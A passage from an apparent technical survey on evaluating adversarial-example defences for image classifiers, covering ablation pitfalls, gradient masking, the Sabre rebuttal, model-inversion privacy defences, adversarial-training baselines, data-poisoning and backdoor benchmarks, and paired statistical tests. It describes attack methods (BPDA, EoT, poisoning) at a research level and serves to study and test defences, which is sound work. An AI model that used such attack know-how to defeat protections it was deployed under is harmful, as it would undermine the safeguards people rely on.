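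$$\underbrace{61-48}_{\text{measured: }13}=\underbrace{45-46}_{\text{true: }-1}+\underbrace{16-2}_{\text{shortfall: }14}.$$

Testing all the combinations of A and T doesn't help if the attack stays the same. T still appears to provide protection, scoring 35 alone under the fixed attack but 0 under the adapted one, and the interaction between the parts adds a second false finding. The interaction is the score with both parts, minus the scores with each alone, plus the score with neither. Under the fixed attack it is $61-48-35+0=-22$, and a reader would probably conclude that A and T partly duplicate each other's protection. Under the adapted attacks it is $45-46-0+0=-1$, and A and T don't duplicate each other's protection because T provides none.

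The attack has to be adapted to each variant with roughly equal effort. Attacking A alone may only require more steps and restarts. Attacking T alone requires a usable substitute for the missing gradient, or averaging if the transformation is random, and attacking the full defence requires all of this together. Someone who adapted the attack only to the full defence would compare its 45% with A's 48% under the unadapted attack and conclude that T does harm.

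One safeguard that takes little effort is to save every adversarial picture found on one variant and try it on the others. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues recommend a form of this for defences that add layers to a baseline, in which the evaluator creates adversarial examples on the baseline and runs them against the defended model. A picture that fools the model counts against it however the attacker found it, so this can only bring the measured robust accuracy closer to the true one.

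### What the 2019 guide asks for

The guide's short section on ablation is mainly about testing the attack, rather than measuring how much each component contributes to the defence. Carlini and colleagues observe that designers often add parts that are not meant to provide security, but to counteract a side effect of the parts that are. These incidental parts can break an attack by accident, so Carlini and colleagues advise attacking a stripped model that keeps only those parts.

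Suppose the designers in the invented example included T only to make all pictures the same size. Following the advice, they would remove A and keep T. The stripped model would have 35% robust accuracy under the fixed attack, although nothing in it is supposed to resist attack, so the designers would know that something was wrong.

But if they thought of T as protective, they would strip out both parts, and the fixed attack would reduce the bare model to 0%, as it should. The attack would pass this check and still overstate the robustness of the full defence by 16 points. Success against the stripped model shows that the attack code works on ordinary networks, but not whether the attack can get through the parts that were removed.

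Other items in the guide partly fill this gap by changing the protective parts instead of removing them:

- If a defence has a constant that should make attacks harder as it rises, the designers should show that the model becomes vulnerable when the constant has a bad value.
- If a defence relies on randomness, they should first fix the random choice and check that the attack succeeds, then restore the randomness gradually and see whether the success rate falls.
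- If a defence contains a part with no usable gradient, they should explain why it needs one and check that attacks succeed on an otherwise undefended model that includes it.

The last of these would expose T under either description, since it requires the T-only variant. The guide also says that anyone who combines several techniques should argue why the combination is useful. However, it lists ablation as a special case that reveals flaws in some evaluations but is unnecessary for many others.

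### Papers that credit the wrong part

Researchers skip ablations across machine learning, not only in security. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, list failure to identify the source of empirical gains among four common faults in the field. They think reviewers' preference for technical novelty may encourage authors to present complicated models. Authors then propose many changes together, although sometimes only one of them produced the improvement. They appear to have done more work than necessary when they did too little, and readers wrongly conclude that every change is needed.

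Their main example comes from language modelling. Researchers had published a series of new network designs and attributed their better scores to the designs. Melis and colleagues showed that the gains came from better tuning of training settings. When tuned equally well, the LSTM, a network for processing sequences that had hardly changed since 1997, outperformed the newer designs.

In that case the scores were right and only the explanation was wrong. In robustness research the score may be wrong too, and an ablation will then divide up a gain that doesn't exist. The 35 and 13 points credited to T look exactly like the results of a careful ablation.

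Lipton and Steinhardt say that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that it can require too much computation to be practical. They also value checking whether results hold under different conditions and studying a model's errors closely. *Using AntiPatterns to avoid MLOps Mistakes* (2021) gives similar advice under the name "bad credit assignment", and suggests measuring a model's errors and robustness when ablation is not feasible. This alternative is not much use for a defence against adversarial examples, because measuring robustness is the hard part.

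### Sabre

Sabre shows how these problems can build up in a published defence. Diallo and Patras (2024) presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. As the paper's full title indicates, the defence filters an input's frequencies and then reconstructs the input. It is designed to stop attackers who alter inputs at test time, including those with complete knowledge of the model.

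Nicholas Carlini, the first author of the 2019 guide, published two critiques on 6 May 2024. In one of them, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024), he complains that the defence paper makes mathematically impossible claims and that its own figures are enough to show that the evaluation had gone wrong. Readers can recognise an impossible claim without running any code. For example, the grey-picture argument rules out any accuracy above guessing at a budget of 0.5.

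*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) is the longer critique and also examines the code. It found clear signs of gradient masking in the published results. It also found that Diallo and Patras had implemented a baseline incorrectly, which made the comparison with earlier work unreliable even without considering the attack.

The masking came from a bug in the evaluation code. When Carlini corrected one line in the original repository, Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%. An ablation run with the original code could not have shown whether the filter or the reconstruction improved robustness, because the faulty line had inflated the scores being compared.

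After Carlini told Diallo and Patras about the bug, they changed the defence by adding a rounding step that their paper had not described. The new code had a second bug, and changing one more line reduced robust accuracy to below that of a baseline.

Rounding causes masking when it flattens the slope that an attack follows, as in the one-pixel classifier of the previous section. It can also give real protection on suitable pictures. Suppose every value in a picture is either 0 or 255, and the defence rounds each value to the nearer of the two. This undoes any change of up to 8 that an attacker makes. A defence that includes rounding therefore needs a comparison with rounding alone.

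In Carlini's comparison, the attack succeeded 21% of the time against the modified Sabre and 13% against rounding alone, so the parts described in the conference paper appeared to make the model easier to attack. A better attack might succeed more often against rounding alone, which would shrink or reverse the difference. But the comparison leaves no evidence that the filter and the reconstruction added any security to the rounding step.

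After the first version of Carlini's paper appeared, Diallo and Patras changed the defence again, and Carlini brought robust accuracy back to 0% by disabling one line of the code during the attack. The later code did not reproduce the numbers in the conference paper either. Carlini last revised his paper on 1 July 2024, and it includes Diallo and Patras's reply word for word, with their comments on ablation and the baseline.

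Each new version made the original claim harder to test. The paper described one defence, the first code release evaluated it with a faulty attack, and the later releases contained other defences. Once the parts of a defence change in response to an attack, earlier results no longer apply, and evaluators have to repeat all the ablations with newly adapted attacks.

### Testing the explanation for a defence

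Authors usually offer a reason why their defence works, and ablation can also test that reason. Lipton and Steinhardt complain that papers often present speculation as explanation. They cite Steinhardt's own earlier claim that high-dimensional data gives attackers more room, which he made without running any experiment on the effect of dimension.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, examine a popular explanation for a family of privacy defences. These defences protect face-recognition models from *model inversion*, an attack that tries to reconstruct what the people in the training data look like. The attacker has the full model and a separate image generator trained on other people's faces. The attack works roughly like this:

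1. Generate a face and measure how confident the target model is that it shows a particular person.
2. Use the model's gradient to adjust the generator's input so that the confidence rises.
3. Repeat, and keep the best faces.

A separate network predicts whose face each reconstruction shows. The *reconstruction rate* is the share of reconstructions for which its top prediction is correct.

The usual explanation is that a model leaks because its internal values depend too much on the training photographs, so a defence should reduce that dependence. A defence called BiDO does this explicitly. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a generalised covariance that also captures non-linear relationships. If $X$ is the photograph, $Y$ its label, $Z_j$ the output of the $j$-th block of the network and $\mathcal{L}$ the ordinary loss, BiDO minimises

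$$\mathcal{L}+\lambda_x\sum_j \mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z_j)-\lambda_y\sum_j \mathrm{HSIC}(Z_j,Y).$$

The first sum penalises dependence on the photograph. The second rewards dependence on the label, so that the network can still recognise people.

Torp and colleagues trained networks on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities. They measured HSIC at four blocks and ran an inversion attack. The table shows some of the results for ResNet-152, a large image network. TL-DMI is a defence that trains only the later layers on the private photographs.

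| Model | Clean accuracy | Reconstruction rate | HSIC at the four blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 95.8% | 88.2% | 71.7, 72.3, 72.7, 72.7 |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 71.7, 72.5, 72.9, 72.6 |
| BiDO, usual weights (0.05, 0.5) | 92.8% | 78.0% | 73.7, 73.7, 73.7, 73.6 |
| BiDO, weights (0.0001, 0) | 94.8% | 84.9% | 70.6, 72.2, 72.7, 72.7 |
| BiDO, weights (0.001, 0) | 94.0% | 81.5% | 2.2, 1.3, 9.3, 71.8 |

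With its usual weights, BiDO did not reduce HSIC, the quantity it was supposed to reduce. TL-DMI protected the photographs far better and left HSIC almost unchanged. The last two rows are the cleanest ablation because they differ only in the weight on the penalty. When that weight was raised, HSIC fell sharply at three of the four blocks, but the reconstruction rate fell by only 3.4 points. Torp and colleagues attacked only 75 of the 530 people for these two models, so even that 3.4-point drop may be due to chance.

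This is good evidence against HSIC as the explanation, but the paper's title makes a broader claim about information. In the last row, HSIC rises from 9.3 at the third block to 71.8 at the fourth. The network computes the fourth block's output from the third block's, so the fourth cannot contain more information about the photograph than the third. HSIC as measured here is therefore a poor guide to how much information a block holds. The experiment does not show whether a defence that removed information would protect the photographs.

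Two more experiments try to examine information more directly. In one, Torp and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training photographs, so that the network could fit them only by memorising each one. It reached 99.6% accuracy on the training photographs and 0.1% on new ones. The inversion attack failed. On a standard measure of facial similarity, the reconstructed faces were at a distance of 1.25 from the real ones, compared with 0.77 for normal labels.

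They conclude that memorisation alone does not cause leakage. But this comparison has the same weakness as the A and T example, because it uses a fixed attack. Model inversion searches for a face that represents a whole category. After shuffling, each category contains photographs of many different people, so there is no typical face to find. The result shows that memorised photographs can be safe from this attack, but an attack aimed at individual records might still expose them.

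In the other experiment, Torp and colleagues deleted 97.8% of the pixels from every photograph before training. The reconstruction rate was 59.2%, compared with 88.1% for the undefended network. The defended network was also less accurate, and less accurate networks tend to leak less, so they trained another undefended network on complete photographs and stopped early, when it had about the same accuracy as the defended one. Its reconstruction rate was 63.4%. Deletion itself therefore accounts for about 4 points of the 29-point reduction, and most of the reduction came from the loss of accuracy.

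That control makes this the most convincing of their experiments, though deleting 97.8% of the pixels is less drastic than it sounds. The photographs have 224 × 224 pixels, so about 1,100 remain, as many as in a 33 × 33 thumbnail. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and a thumbnail that size is often enough to recognise a face. The generator supplies the missing detail (attacks run without the model, discussed later, can show how much a generator contributes on its own). The experiment shows that an attacker can reconstruct a likeness even when the model hasn't seen most of the picture, but not that the model had little information about the person.

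### A rival explanation and its own ablation

Torp and colleagues propose that the defences work by making networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help with classification but are invisible to people and easy to disrupt. An attacker who reconstructs such patterns gets an image that doesn't look like anyone. If this is right, networks that are better protected against inversion should be less robust to adversarial examples.

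Nearly every network had 0% robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget of about 8/255, so the experiments used much smaller budgets. At 0.0005, or about an eighth of one brightness step, the undefended ResNet-152 had 89.9% robust accuracy and the TL-DMI model had 0%. Across 18 models, a linear formula based on clean accuracy and robust accuracy at three budgets explained about 93% of the variation in reconstruction rates.

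Eighteen models is a small sample for a regression with four inputs. Torp and colleagues report a significant relationship at every budget, but in the linear version the confidence interval for the 0.0005 budget includes zero. They do find a significant relationship at that budget in a second version, designed for outcomes between 0 and 1, and say that the pattern holds in 56 variants of the analysis. As they point out, these results do not prove causation.

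To get causal evidence, they deliberately added the proposed cause. Adversarial training takes a picture of a cat, alters it slightly so that the network answers "dog", and teaches the network to answer "cat" anyway. *Anti-adversarial training* teaches it to answer "dog" instead, which rewards the network for using the alteration. A constant $\lambda$ sets how much the anti-adversarial term counts alongside ordinary training.

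Torp and colleagues trained ten networks and randomly assigned half to include the added term ($\lambda$ above zero). The reconstruction rate was 84% without the term and 6.5% with it. Ablation studies rarely use random assignment with several networks in each group, and a difference this large leaves no real doubt that the term caused the reduction under this attack.

It is less certain why the term protected the photographs. Torp and colleagues ran the inversion attacks with the attacks' original code and settings and did not adapt them to the new training. Their main anti-adversarial network kept only 11.9% accuracy under changes of 0.00001, about a four-hundredth of one brightness step. A network whose answers change that easily probably has very erratic gradients, and an inversion attack depends on those gradients. The term could have protected the photographs by removing recognisable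 features, as Torp and colleagues believe, or by making the gradients too erratic for the attack to follow. Their explanation would be much stronger if the reconstruction rate stayed near 6.5% when an attacker averaged the gradient over many small random changes to the face.

They also varied $\lambda$, which is the test of a tunable constant that the 2019 guide recommends.

| $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Reconstruction rate | Robust accuracy at 0.00001 |
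| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 93.6% | 9.9% | 30.7% |
| 0.04 | 93.9% | 5.8% | 11.9% |
| 0.06 | 93.1% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 0.10 | 92.1% | 6.4% | 14.6% |
| 0.15 | 89.9% | 7.1% | 3.6% |

In the first four rows, the networks that are easier to fool also leak less, as the explanation predicts. The last row doesn't fit this pattern, since it has the lowest robust accuracy but a higher reconstruction rate than three of the others. Each row is a single network, and the attack targeted only 75 people for every network except the one at 0.04, so differences of a point or two mean little. The lowest setting already provides nearly all of the protection.

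### Parts that hide each other

Ablation can mislead even when the attack is perfect. The invented defences below each have two parts, P and Q, and their robust accuracies are exact.

| Invented example | Neither | P only | Q only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts that overlap | 0% | 40% | 40% | 41% |
| Parts that need each other | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

When the parts overlap, removing either one reduces the gain by only one point. A table of removals would therefore make both look unimportant, although together they provide all 41 points. When the parts need each other, removing either one eliminates the entire 30-point gain, so their measured contributions add up to 60 points. Adding the parts one at a time gives the opposite impression in both cases. Only testing every combination shows how the parts interact.

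Overlap between parts of a defence is especially troublesome when both parts mask gradients. Suppose a defence rounds its inputs and produces extreme logits. If evaluators remove only the rounding, the extreme logits still reduce the gradient to zero. If they normalise only the logits, the rounding still flattens the slope. PGD fails each time and the measured robustness hardly changes, so neither part looks like the source of the problem. The measured robustness falls only when the evaluators remove both, and even then they need an adapted attack to tell masking from real protection.

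### The cost of doing it properly

Testing every combination of five parts requires up to 32 trained networks and 32 adapted attacks. Repeating each training run five times, as Torp and colleagues did for their two groups, would bring the number of networks to 160. Even a finished attack can take a lot of computing time to run. In the FaceScrub attacks where they targeted 75 people instead of all 530, Torp and colleagues cut the computing time by more than 80%, but the results were less certain.

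The main limit on ablation experiments is often human time. According to Carlini and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing the defences from a 2018 conference as evaluating the security of their re-implementations. Outsiders who want to run an ablation must also re-implement the defence unless the released code lets them switch off each part separately.

Language models might eventually take over some of the attack design. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) test whether such models can break published defences on their own, which security researchers now do by hand. A model that could do this reliably would make it practical to adapt an attack to each of the 32 variants, though each attack would still need the same sanity tests as a hand-written one.

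## Controlled comparisons of training settings and baselines

An ablation compares a defence with reduced versions of itself. To claim progress, researchers also have to compare the defence with an existing method, and the result depends on how well someone trained that method. Sabre's inventors implemented a baseline incorrectly, but even a correctly implemented baseline can be weak if its training settings, such as training length and step size, are poorly chosen. Researchers have a strong incentive to tune these settings for their own method, and may be tempted to copy the baseline's settings, or just its score, from an older paper.

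Let $R(m,s)$ be the robust accuracy of method $m$ trained with settings $s$. If the new method $D$ uses settings $s_D$ and the baseline $B$ uses $s_B$, the gain has two parts:

$$R(D,s_D)-R(B,s_B)=\underbrace{R(D,s_D)-R(B,s_D)}_{\text{due to the method}}+\underbrace{R(B,s_D)-R(B,s_B)}_{\text{due to the settings}}.$$

A controlled comparison gives both methods the same settings, which makes the second part zero.

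### Adversarial training

The usual baseline is adversarial training. Most papers use the version that Aleksander Madry and four colleagues proposed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It works like this:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network in its current state, often for ten steps.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the true labels.
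4. Adjust the network's parameters slightly to lower that loss.
5. Repeat with the next batch. One pass through all the training images is an epoch, and a run often takes 100 or 200 of them.

The procedure is an approximate solution to

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\delta$ for the change to the image. PGD handles the inner maximum and ordinary training the outer minimum. It isn't obvious that training on the altered images lowers the worst-case loss, since the worst change depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that it does for smooth functions, provided the attack finds the true maximum.

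Two training settings matter a lot in the comparisons below. The learning rate controls how much each step adjusts the parameters, and researchers usually cut it sharply once or twice during training. Weight decay shrinks all the parameters a little at every step.

### How much TRADES gained over the plain method

TRADES, a variant that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, was for a while the best-known improvement on adversarial training. It minimises

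$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big).$$

The first term penalises errors on the original image. The second penalises any difference between the network's predictions on the original and altered images, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) raised the first serious challenge in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with the plain method and measured its robustness throughout. Robust accuracy peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then fell for the rest of the run, although the network kept improving on its training images. This *robust overfitting* lowered robust accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 categories) and 22.8 on ImageNet. Ordinary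 training rarely has this problem, so researchers were used to training for as long as they could.

Rice and colleagues then ran TRADES using its public code and found the same decline. The figures below are theirs, converted from error rates to robust accuracy.

| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | End of training | Best checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain adversarial training | 48.6% | 56.8% |
| TRADES | 49.4% | 55.9% |

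The published TRADES score came from an early checkpoint. The best TRADES checkpoint scores 7.3 points higher than the final checkpoint of a network trained with plain adversarial training, but 0.9 points lower than that network's best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match almost all recent improvements on adversarial training.

That claim was too strong. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that TRADES already stopped early, so something else had to explain why the plain method now did so well. They compared the settings in 21 papers on adversarial training. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300 and the batch size from 32 to 256. Nine papers used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. TRADES used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005.

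Pang and colleagues retrained both methods with each value. The scores below are for the same network design under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is much stronger than a short run of PGD.

| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain adversarial training | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

With equal weight decay, TRADES leads the plain method by 2.2 or 1.6 points, depending on the value. TRADES leads by 5.1 points if only it gets the better value, and trails by 1.3 points if only the plain method does. Rice and colleagues corrected one unfair comparison but seem to have made another in the opposite direction.

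Weight decay is easy to overlook because it hardly affects clean accuracy. When it was raised from 0.0001 to 0.0005, the plain method's robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.4% to 52.2%, while clean accuracy stayed between 85.9% and 86.1%. Someone who tuned weight decay on unaltered images would have had no reason to choose the higher value.

A third study supports the equal-settings comparison. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) used early stopping and a weight decay of 0.0005 throughout. TRADES reached 51.91% and the plain method 50.80%. But the plain method reached 51.81% when it was trained against a budget of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255 and still tested at 8/255. So TRADES probably has a real advantage of one or two points over the standard recipe, but raising the training budget alone closes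 most of that gap.

### Model size, extra data and activation functions

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks to see what robustness depends on. Extra data had the largest effect. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels assigned by another classifier, raised the plain method's robustness from 50.80% to 58.41%. A new selection of the same size, made with a different classifier, added another 0.7 points, but doubling it to a million images lowered the score slightly. A defence trained on extra data therefore needs a baseline trained on exactly the same extra data.

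Larger networks were more robust. Averaging a network's parameters over the course of training also improved robustness, by 1.41 points, which was more than TRADES added. Replacing the usual activation function (the non-linear function applied inside each layer) with a smoother one called SiLU added 0.8 points. Other smooth functions did not reliably help, contrary to earlier results on ImageNet.

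Combining these changes gave 65.88% with extra data, 6.35 points above the previous record. The new network had 267 million parameters, compared with 36 million for the previous record-holder. With a network of the old size, the improvement was 3.27 points, so roughly half of the 6.35-point gain came from size.

Even when networks are trained with the same settings, a weak attack can overstate the robustness of some more than others. One large network, trained with a method called MART, had 71.08% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under stronger attacks. A comparison of carefully matched networks that used only 20-step PGD would have overstated the MART network's robust accuracy by about ten points.

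### One codebase for twenty methods

Uneven settings are still a problem. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) re-implemented about twenty methods of fast adversarial training, most of which save time by replacing PGD with a single attack step. Every method used the same network, 100 epochs, no extra data and three training runs.

Pan and Yao's results depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Plain PGD training reached 44.33% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and 15 of the 19 faster methods scored higher. With weight averaging, PGD training reached 50.49%, which none of the faster methods matched. The best of them, NuAT, reached 50.10% in less than half the time. Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method, so the averaged baseline is the fair one. Compared with that baseline, the faster methods greatly reduce computing time but don't improve robustness on CIFAR-10.

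Using the same settings for every method can also be unfair, because they may suit some methods better than others. NuAT was the best fast method on CIFAR-10 but the worst on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. A later paper, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), reports that the kind of penalty NuAT uses is harmful on the harder datasets when its strength is left unchanged. A weaker penalty might have given a very different ranking.

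The alternative is to give each method equal tuning effort. *SORA* (2026), which proposes another fast method, fixes its own settings for all datasets and lets the baselines have different ones where needed. For many baselines the search took at least as long as the search for the new method. This is harder to verify than identical settings, but it is closer to what a user wants to know, which is how well each method works when someone competent sets it up. (The same applies to DP-SGD as a privacy baseline, which a later section covers.)

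### Poisoning attacks under one protocol

Researchers who invent attacks also choose favourable settings. In data poisoning, the attacker alters some of the training images so that the trained model misclassifies a chosen target. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-created the original tests of four well-known attacks, then ran all four under one protocol with a perturbation budget of 8/255, random targets and modern training. In one version, they trained only the last layer of an existing network on the poisoned images. In the other, they trained a whole network from scratch.

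| Success rate on CIFAR-10 | Original set-up | Common protocol, last layer only | Common protocol, from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 2.7% |

The hidden-trigger backdoor moves from last place to first when the network is trained from scratch, but the attacks' success rates then differ by at most 2 points, too little to rank them after 100 trials. The fall in success rates from 69–92% to below 3% is beyond doubt. Results within the common protocol are better evidence that the rankings are unstable. When only the last layer was trained, feature collision succeeded less often than convex polytope on CIFAR-10 (22% against 33%) but far more often on TinyImageNet (49% against 14%).

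Schwarzschild and colleagues also changed the original set-ups one item at a time. Training the victim with a standard optimiser and randomly flipped and cropped images, as is common practice, cut the success rate of the feature collision attack from 92% to 51% and that of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. If a defence includes flipping and cropping and the undefended model doesn't, the defence's measured gain includes protection that ordinary training already provides.

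Differences in training settings can change scores considerably while barely changing a ranking. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) compares attacks on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. For one standard type of network, tuning the attacked network instead of using a fixed configuration changed the attacks' scores by between −9.2 and +15.3 points, but their average ranks moved by at most a third of a place.

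### Sampling error and paired tests

Many of the gains in this section are only a point or two, so chance matters. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ randomly chosen images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

This formula gave the earlier figure of 1.6 points for 1,000 images at 50% accuracy. For the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, it gives 0.5 points. If two models were each tested on a separate set of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}\approx 0.7$ points, and a gain of one point could easily be due to chance.

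But researchers normally test both models on the same images. If the test set happens to contain many hard pictures, both scores drop together and the difference hardly changes. A paired test takes this into account by ignoring every image on which both models are right or both are wrong. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the new model gets right under attack, and $c$ the number that only the baseline gets right. If the models were equally good, $b$ and $c$ would differ only by chance, and

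$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

would rarely be above 2 or below −2. This is McNemar's test.

Suppose the new model scores 51% and the baseline 50% on 10,000 images, so that $b-c=100$.

| Images on which the models differ | $b$ | $c$ | $z$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 550 | 450 | 3.2 |
| 3,000 | 1,550 | 1,450 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 2,550 | 2,450 | 1.4 |

The same one-point gain is strong evidence in the first row and weak evidence in the last, where the result matches the unpaired calculation. Readers can't calculate $b$ and $c$ from two accuracies, so authors have to run the test themselves or publish the result for each image.

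### Variation between training runs

A paired test compares two trained networks, but a paper usually makes a claim about two training *methods*. Training starts from random parameters and takes the images in random order, so the same method gives a somewhat different network each time. Testing on more images does nothing to reduce this variation. Only more training runs do. With $k_D$ and $k_B$ runs and standard deviations $s_D$ and $s_B$ between them, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

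$$\sqrt{\frac{s_D^2}{k_D}+\frac{s_B^2}{k_B}}.$$

Gowal and colleagues trained their baseline ten times and got 50.80 ± 0.23%. If TRADES varies about as much, its lead of 1.11 points is more than four standard errors, so luck in training is unlikely to explain it. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET, a fast method that Pan and Yao had invented with two colleagues, scored 19.88 ± 0.09%, and averaged PGD training scored 19.77 ± 0.16%, over three runs each. Pan and Yao say that LIET surpasses averaged PGD training, but the gap of 0.11 points is about one standard error, so luck could explain it.

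Some fast methods vary far more because of *catastrophic overfitting*, in which the network loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks partway through a run while still resisting the single-step attack it trains on. In one of Pan's runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Pan proposes keeping a running average of the network's parameters and returning to it when robustness drops. Without this, his method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. At that rate, a researcher who trained the method three times would see no collapse one time in eight.

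With the safeguard, Pan reports 50.45 ± 0.20% on CIFAR-10 over four runs. He takes his baselines from the FastAT benchmark, and his result is 0.35 points, or about 2.4 standard errors, above NuAT. That difference is suggestive but not conclusive with so few runs. On CIFAR-100, his lead over the best fast method is 0.51 points, or more than six standard errors.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Because of robust overfitting, researchers have to choose which checkpoint to report, and many have chosen the one that scored best on the test images. Suppose a run produces ten checkpoints, each with a true robust accuracy of 50%, and their scores on 10,000 test images have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best score will on average be about 0.8 points too high, or about 2.4 points with 1,000 images. Real checkpoints from one run misclassify many of the same images, so the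 inflation is usually smaller.

Rice and colleagues measured how much choosing a checkpoint by its test score inflates the result for a small network. They set aside 1,000 training images as a validation set and chose the checkpoint that did best on those, which scored 53.1% on the test images. The best checkpoint by test score reached 53.3%. In this single run, evaluated on 10,000 images, selecting by test score therefore added 0.2 points, while early stopping itself added several. A validation set keeps the benefit of early stopping without inflating the score. However, it does not prevent the indirect overfitting to test data that *SORA* warns can happen when a whole field tunes its methods on the same few datasets for years.

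The attack on the validation images has to be strong as well. Pan and Yao chose checkpoints by ten-step PGD, and a method called ELLE scored 50.74 ± 3.46% under that attack on the test images and 32.46 ± 25.27% under AutoAttack. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give the AutoAttack figures. The three ten-step PGD scores varied so little that none can have been below 46%. Pan and Yao therefore apparently selected a network with almost no robustness, because gradient masking made it look as good as the others.

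### Credit for small gains

Gains from better settings still count. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added about 3.5 points to the plain method's accuracy under AutoAttack without extra computation. For someone who needs a robust classifier, that gain is as useful as an equal one from a new theory.

Small gains can also add up. Gowal and colleagues tested three changes separately and gained 1.11 points from TRADES, 1.41 from weight averaging and 0.8 from SiLU, or 3.3 in total. In a somewhat larger network, the three together (with a larger batch size) gave about 3.9 points over the plain method. The combined gain can also be smaller than the sum. Pang and colleagues gained 0.55 points from label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence, and 0.51 from a smooth activation function, but 0.82 from both together.

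If a paper credits a new loss function with a gain that came from better weight decay, other researchers will spend their time refining the loss. Those who already use the better weight decay will see no improvement from adopting the new loss. Retraining the old baseline with the new settings would prevent this and would add only one row to the results table.

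## Attacks by independent researchers and shared benchmarks

Even when a defence and its baseline are trained with the same settings, the researchers who propose the defence usually choose the attack used to test it. Once that attack fails, they have little reason to look for a stronger one. Outsiders do have a reason to keep looking, because they can publish a paper about breaking the defence. This incentive does little harm when they succeed, since anyone can check that the attack works.

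In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked each defence only within its stated threat model, although they note that imperceptible adversarial examples are often easy to find outside it.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on *obfuscated gradients*, a form of gradient masking that results from the design of the defence. Athalye and colleagues defeated six completely and one partly, mostly with substitute slopes (BPDA) and averaging over randomness (EoT). The table shows the cases where they quote the figure reported by the defence's inventors.

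| Defence | Robust accuracy claimed | After the outside attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1111110000. It made adversarial training less effective, probably because its inventors had trained the network on adversarial examples from their own weak attack. Without the encoding, adversarial training kept 47% accuracy against perturbations of the same maximum size. The inventors' published results already contained a sign that their attack was weak, since their white-box attack lowered accuracy only to 80%, while adversarial examples made on a different model lowered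 it to 67%.

The researchers who proposed random resizing as a defence considered a stronger attack that covered more of the random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Averaging over random draws was enough to defeat the defence.

Defense-GAN, the partly defeated defence, replaces each picture of a handwritten digit with a similar one from an image generator. It kept 55% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues argue that accuracy would have fallen to 0% if the replacement step had been perfect, and that only the step's imprecision obstructed their attack.

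Adversarial training, as Madry and colleagues proposed it, and cascade adversarial training both held up under independent attack. The reported accuracy of cascade adversarial training was only 16% at about half the usual perturbation budget, and the independent researchers measured 15%. Plain adversarial training keeps over 70% at that budget. A defence can therefore hold up under re-attack because its inventors measured it properly, even if it is weak.

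### Thirteen defences with adaptive evaluations

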